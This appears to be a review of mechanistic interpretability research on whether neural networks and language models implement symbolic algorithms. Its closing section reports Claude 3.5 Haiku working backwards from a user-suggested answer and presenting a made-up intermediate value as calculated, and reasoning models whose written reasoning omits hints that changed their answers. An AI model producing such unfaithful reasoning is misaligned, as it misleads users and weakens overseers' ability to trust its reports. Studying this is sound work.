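Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. If we picture four cards as the corners of a tetrahedron, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection, which we can describe either by a matrix or by saying which corner goes where. Five cards work the same way, but with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. On their account, a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of points, which makes 25. This explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, which would need 100 neurons.

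### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method is based on the idea that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input.

The hand-built network for the equality puzzle can be checked without running every input. If the items are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are about 104 million possible inputs, but the output depends only on the gaps within the two pairs, which leaves three cases. If both gaps are zero, the output is correctly zero. If only one is zero, the output is 0.01 times the other gap, which is correctly positive. If neither is zero, the output is wrong only when one gap is more than 199 times the other, which can't happen with gaps between 1 and 100. The network is therefore 100% accurate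 on these inputs. Someone who believed that it compared the first item with the third could not check it this way.

A trained network never matches its explanation exactly, so the proof starts from an idealised network that does. It calculates how much higher the right answer scores there than any other answer, then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Where the lead is bigger than this bound, the real network must also be right. Any guarantee this gives is valid even if the explanation is false, because the procedure measures the difference using the real weights.

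Wu and colleagues tested two explanations of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles by using each to prove a minimum accuracy. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. A proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks for which this proof failed did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points.

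A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset proof may have failed because it made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Interventions were not decisive either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the intervention tests by Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset explanation was false, the effects were in the same direction as in the original tests.

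The compact-proof method favors explanations that are simple as well as accurate, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes. This should help against trivial mappings, because an alignment map with a separately chosen answer for every swap would save no work: the proof would have to check each entry. But the guarantee covers only the network's answers, and two different explanations could both lead to short proofs. The method is also hard to scale up. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* used one-layer transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers, and found that even in these, small unexplained errors add up and weaken the guarantee.

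### A transformer that searches trees

Finding a path through a tree looks more like reasoning from premises to a conclusion than addition or card shuffling does. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on this task in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. Each tree had 16 nodes, with one-way links leading from a root down through its branches. The input listed the links in random order and named a goal and the root, and the network had to write out the path from the root to the goal. The network had six layers and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

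The hard part is choosing a branch, because the right choice depends on links further down. Suppose the links are 1→4, 1→7, 4→9 and 9→12, the root is 1 and the goal is 12. The network works backwards from the goal:

- The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so the hidden state for 12 now also contains 9. It also copies the goal, 12, to the final position.
- The second layer finds the link that ends in 12 and copies its start, 9, to the final position.
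- The third layer does the same for 9 and copies 4.
- The fourth layer does the same for 4 and copies 1, which is the root.

The final position now holds the whole path, and the network outputs 4 as the next step. Symbolic AI programs have long used this procedure, called backward chaining.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their interpretation with causal scrubbing. If the third layer supplies the node two links above the goal, then swapping in its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should not affect the network's performance. Swaps like this preserved close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five links. The six layers can climb at most five links because the first is used for copying.

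On longer paths, the network also chains backwards from other nodes, stores these partial paths at positions whose original contents it no longer uses, and joins them at the end. Replacing the partial paths with ones from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, hardly any at five, and a clear effect beyond that. The last two layers also favour children of the current node that are not dead ends. This heuristic can be wrong, but it often works because long paths in these trees have few branches.

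Within its limit, this network has several marks of a symbolic reasoner. The final position works like a variable that can hold any node, each step applies the same rule to whatever it holds, and the network can recombine familiar links into new trees. But each layer has its own weights, so the network has learned five separate copies of the rule for climbing one link. A program with a loop would reuse one copy until it reached the root, whereas this network can apply the rule at most five times.

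The limit comes from doing the whole search in a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can trace the path from goal to root, using the same weights at every step, if it writes one node at a time and reads its own output before the next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders. They also made the task easier by giving each node two symbols, one for when it starts a link and another for when it ends one.

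### Counting the explanations that pass

In all these cases, researchers tested a few candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) could test nearly every candidate because their networks were so small. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which checks whether two inputs differ. The equality puzzle requires the same check for each pair.

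"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports an exhaustive search of a small network trained to compute XOR. The search found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers when the rest of the network was deleted. The units in each circuit could be labeled with logical operations, such as AND and OR, in several ways that fitted their activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such labelings on average, for about 45,500 explanations in total. The paper also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for units that matched their variables perfectly under interchange interventions. This gave 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

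When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations.

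These counts partly reflect how simple the task is. XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few ways to tell algorithms apart. Méloux and colleagues also count an algorithm twice if it fits two different sets of units. But they found different algorithms that passed the same tests, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. They suggest either requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or accepting several explanations if all help to predict and control the network.

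Later papers suggest that larger models have the same problem, but they disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different parts but did the same job, so counting circuits would overstate the number of mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the alternative circuits it tested were not interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

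*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing between explanations. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the hidden states of one network's variants resemble the other network's hidden states as closely as they resemble the original's, the two networks probably work the same way. This could merge many explanations that differ only in detail. It would not help with a network that fits two truly different algorithms, because the algorithms are not equivalent if some other network fits only one of them.

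### Networks compiled from known programs

Checking such a method requires networks whose algorithm is already known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. The researchers wrote the programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, then turned each program into a network and made 100 variants of each network. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

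Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, automatically translates a RASP program into a transformer's weights. Researchers can then check whether a method for finding circuits recovers the program. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Each variable usually has its own part of the hidden state, most weights are zero, and there are no traces of memorised answers. A method could succeed on compiled networks and still fail on a network that spreads several variables over the same units.

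InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, reduces this difference by training its networks from random weights. Training continues until interchange interventions have the effects that a known program predicts and parts outside the program's circuit have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks. But because the benchmark uses interchange interventions to decide whether a network implements the program, it can't show whether passing them is enough for a network to implement an algorithm.

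Both collections also consist mainly of algorithms that people thought of first. Training can find procedures that few programmers would write, such as adding two numbers by placing them on five circles and comparing cosines. A method that can recover a sorting program might miss such procedures.

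## Studies of large language models

Researchers study large language models by choosing a narrow task and looking for the components that matter for it. They have not worked out how a whole large model computes, as they have for small networks that add numbers by representing them as points on a circle or that search through trees. Some studies of large models report symbolic mechanisms and others report collections of shortcuts, sometimes in the same model.

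### Attention heads that handle symbols

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that psychologists had used to argue that people process symbols. The model sees two examples, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the incomplete "ks ixe". Both examples have the pattern ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "ixe". The items are random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), so associations from training don't help. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B was right 95% of the time.

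Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three steps, each carried out by its own group of attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in a text:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads record the role of each example's last token, A if it matches the first token and B if it matches the second.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing token.
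- In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the incomplete example and output it.

To test the first step, the researchers paired the text above with an ABB text made from the same tokens. Its first example was "ilege iac iac" and its incomplete example was "ixe ks", so the answer was again "ks". They then copied the heads' output at the last token of each example from the ABB text into the ABA text. Both texts have "iac" at the end of the first example and "ks" as the answer, so copying information about that token or the answer would change nothing. But if the heads record roles, the model should treat the examples as ABB and answer "ixe". Copying the output shifted the model's preference toward "ixe".

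Similar patches located the other two groups. Deleting the highest-scoring heads of any one kind soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Deleting the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

The study repeated the patching on 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The nine models outside the GPT-2 family, including the one studied first, were nearly perfect when given ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

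This is good evidence that a record of roles, which applies to arbitrary tokens, affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model runs the whole three-step algorithm. The researchers counted a head if patching it shifted the model's preference by an average reliably above zero. Interchange-intervention accuracy would be a stricter measure, because a shift in preference does not always change the answer.

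The heads meet some criteria for a symbolic reasoner better than others. Their outputs keep traces of the particular tokens, so they are not fully independent of content. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a different set, so part of the output records the role alone. Yang and colleagues assumed, based on other research, that the model can bind a role to a token. They also found the three stages in puzzles about letter sequences and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but the verbal analogies relied on partly different heads. The models therefore seem to reuse a general plan more than a single mechanism. The researchers leave open whether the models implement symbolic processes exactly or only approximate them, and note that the content of a problem affects human reasoning too.

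### When the symbolic heads appear

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was already working while the models still gave mostly wrong answers. Patching in activations from runs with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% when the model had seen one example, and from 1% to 56% when it had seen none. Poor performance therefore does not prove that a model lacks the mechanism.

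In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained their own networks on a similar task with one example. Their main network had the same design as GPT-2 Small, yet it developed symbol abstraction heads, so that design can support them. It did not develop the other two kinds of head, and instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the hidden state at the last position until the right token was in the part that determines the output.

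They mainly measured the flip rate, which is how often adding the average difference between the two roles to the hidden state changed the answer to the one the other rule would give. Among networks trained on two rules, the rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. The networks with 100 tokens still solved new problems correctly. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised their flip rate to 95%, and training on two rules for much longer also raised it sharply. Before that rise, the networks already performed well on new problems by using a method based on token statistics.

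That method failed when the researchers changed the statistics. In one experiment, every token appeared in only one role during training, and the test reversed the roles. Networks with 100-token vocabularies failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies passed.

A plain network with no attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%. A high flip rate therefore shows that a record of the role controls the answer, but not how the network makes or uses that record, which Li and Webb say is still unknown for the network without attention. Grant and colleagues showed that edits of this kind can work through pathways that natural inputs never use.

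Smolensky and colleagues (2025) show that a new type of transformer can run symbolic programs. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, they compile programs from a symbolic language into this transformer and show that the language can express any computation. They note that this result concerns what transformers can compute, not what they learn.

### Learning to follow variable assignments

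Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, much smaller than a modern language model, on short programs. Each program had sixteen assignments, followed by a variable whose value the network had to give. For example, if the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. The network had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore the others.

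The model learned in three stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favouring numbers on the first two lines, where long chains often begin. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

The researchers traced the final method by changing the number at the start of a chain and patching the resulting activations into the original run. In the example, the 8 moves from the first assignment to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and then to the query. One attention head handled both the second and third links, which is some evidence of a shared rule, but other heads mostly handled the first link.

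The network also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the network usually passed the number straight to the end of the program. This shortcut depended on the program's usual length, and accuracy on these cases dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Accuracy did not drop this way when the answer was on a later line. The same network therefore used a fairly general procedure for some inputs and a narrow shortcut for others, a difference that could not be seen from its near-perfect test score.

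The network also followed chains of up to 13 assignments accurately, except when the answer was on one of the first two lines. This seems to show a rule that works at any length, but a number that moved one link per layer could not travel 13 links through the network's 12 layers. The network may combine links in some way the traced examples don't reveal. The task may also have been easier than it appears. If these programs had the usual sixteen assignments, a chain of 13 left only three other lines that could supply a wrong number.

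Probe results for this network were misleading. A linear probe at the end of each line recovered the values of all the variables only 8.9% of the time. But swapping the parts of the hidden state that held a number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the parts that held a variable's name did so in 87%. The probe tested whether a single hidden state contained the whole list of values, while the network stored them at separate positions along the chain.

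### Binding names to things

Researchers had thought that language models bind entities mainly by their position in a text. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question of who loves pie, the model would find that pie is in the second pair and then fetch the person from that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this account fails for longer lists. They designed pairs of texts in which different methods of retrieval would give different answers after a patch:

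| Place in the list | Original text | Donor text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question in the original text is what Tim loves, and the question in the donor text is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the donor run into the original run, just before the model retrieved its answer. If that state holds a position, "second", the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it holds a direct pointer to the donor's answer, the model should answer "pie".

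The models used all three mechanisms, relying on position, the name and the pointer. With twenty groups of entities, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where it often indicated a neighbouring group. There, the name and the pointer supplied more precise information. The pattern held in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

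On one task, the researchers predicted the probability Gemma-2 2B would give each possible answer. A formula that mixed all three methods scored 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the model's real probabilities. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also finds that in Gemma-2 2B, position explains retrieval well at the edges of a list and much less well in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the parts of attention that match entities by order from those that match them by name.

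An experimenter can redirect the retrieval and get a predictable answer, which shows that these models bind variables. But a symbolic program would find the tenth item on a list the same way as the first, while the models combine three methods, and how much each matters depends on the item's position. Someone who tested only lists of two or three items would have described a simpler algorithm than the one the models use.

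### Keeping track of changes

A reasoner also has to update its bindings. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2 2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1 70B what seven boxes contained, gave instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asked what one box contained. The obvious program for this task would keep a list of each box's contents and revise it after every instruction.

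The models seemed to gather the relevant information all at once, only after the question. At the last token before the answer, probes on CodeLlama predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30% (guessing would give about 12%). The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers, which they would have if the model worked through the instructions layer by layer.

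The network that followed assignments shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks information. Tang and colleagues have stronger evidence that the models handled removal by marking the removed object with a tag that suppressed it everywhere, instead of deleting its link to one box. A tag like this should cause mistakes when, for example, someone removes an object from one box and the same kind of object is still in another. The researchers used the mechanism to predict failures that existing tests had missed, confirmed several of them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

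*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies a circuit that language models use to rebind objects after two boxes swap contents. It covers only a single swap and leaves open whether the same circuit handles several swaps or ordinary stories.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a natural place to look for a symbolic procedure, because people know several good procedures for doing it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for one in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and examined the individual neurons that affected the answer.

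Most of the important neurons followed simple rules. One might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers in the problem is even or ends in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the probability of every answer that fits its pattern. If one neuron responds to answers in the 150s and another to answers that end in 8, both make 158 more likely. Deleting the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of other important neurons. In Pythia, this mechanism appeared early in training, so it had not replaced an earlier general method.

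"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" calls the way language models do arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", because the neurons contribute independently and in no particular order. None of the steps corresponds to carrying a digit. This fits the later finding that an apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B was an artefact of the search.

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues' study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, circuit tracing, produces a diagram of the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one answer.

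For 36 + 59, the diagram showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer at around 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text, such as citations where the year of a journal volume depends on adding the volume number to the journal's starting date. One would expect a general rule to be reused in this way.

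The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed an intermediate step for Texas, which led to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a two-step inference and a learned association both contributed.

These diagrams describe a replacement model. A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the original neurons. Only a few of the 30 million features are active at a time, and many are easy to interpret. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude. They also copy the original attention patterns without explaining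 how the model produced them.

The replacement could therefore reach the same answer as Claude by different steps, so a diagram by itself shows only how Claude might have reached its answer. For a smaller test model, the best replacement without corrections chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

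The researchers made the California change in the original model, so that experiment adds evidence about Claude itself. It supports the claim that something in Claude carries the identity of the state, though it does not confirm every arrow in the diagram. The method also has an advantage over searching for an alignment map. The researchers did not specify a state or a last digit in advance, so the method was less likely to find a variable just because they expected one.

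### Whether enough heuristics make a rule

One reason to say that a set of heuristics can implement a rule is that every algorithm eventually relies on narrow parts. A child who adds by carrying has memorised only the sums of single digits, but uses them to add numbers of any length. Geiger and colleagues stress that a computation can be described in more or less detail. A list of heuristics could therefore be a detailed description of something that follows a simpler rule.

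Claude's two paths show how this could work. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if one path places the answer between 88 and 97 and the other gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. Together, the two apparently rough methods form an exact procedure, as long as the estimate is close enough. The procedure is general, though it differs from the one taught in schools. If the model uses it, a bad estimate combined with the right last digit should make the answer wrong by a multiple of ten.

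The argument against is that covering every case shows only that a system computes the right function, which the 81-row table for the equality puzzle also does. If we describe the rule as the single step "output the sum", any network that adds correctly implements it, because there are no intermediate steps to check. If the rule includes a carry, some state of the network has to correspond to the carry, and a set of heuristics that covers every case may have no such state. Evans and Davies would add that the heuristics lack a common cause. Correcting the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would leave the other ranges unchanged.

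Checking how the mechanism extends to new numbers may be the best way to decide between these views. A model that needs new neurons for each new range of numbers has something closer to a table, while one that uses the same components for numbers it has never seen has something closer to a rule. By this test, Claude's component for last digits is closer to a rule than a neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180, even though both are narrow.

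A model may implement a symbolic reasoner only in part. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that because sophisticated mechanisms and crude heuristics exist in the same model, one should ask which mechanism performs a given task and how general it is. The network that followed variable assignments is a clear example of this mixture.

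### When the model writes out its reasoning

Most of these studies look at answers that a model gives immediately. Current models often write many steps before answering, and in that case the system that reasons includes the text as well as the network. To find z in the earlier program, a model could write "b is 8, so q is 8, so z is 8", reading each statement back before writing the next. As Tang and colleagues note, several studies have found that this eases the limit set by the number of layers, because the text holds intermediate results.

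A language model combined with the text it writes can look much more symbolic than the network alone. The written symbols are discrete, a complex statement physically contains its parts, and the same weights process every step. The combined system resembles the tape machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn called classical. But the network could still choose each step by heuristics, so the text might follow a rule of logic that no part of the network contains.

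The written steps must also help to produce the answer, which we can test by editing them. When a model writes "2 + 3 = 5, so the total is 5 × 4" and we change both 5s to 6, it should answer 24 if it relies on the text. If it still answers 20, it may have worked out the answer separately, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, and also cut it short to see whether the model still gave the same answer. On some multiple-choice tests, the written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. Whether the text is part of the mechanism therefore depends on the task, even for one model.

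The reasoning a model writes out can affect its answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude couldn't compute the cosine. A diagram of the model's computation showed it working backwards from 4 to find a value that would give that answer. Claude then wrote down that value as though it had calculated it.

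Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These figures may not apply to the newer models that have replaced both.

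Even meaningless text can help a transformer solve problems. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to answer after a row of dots, and the transformers solved some problems that they could not solve without the dots. The extra positions gave the networks more room to compute in their hidden states. In such a case the text is part of the system that finds the answer, but none of the reasoning is written in it.
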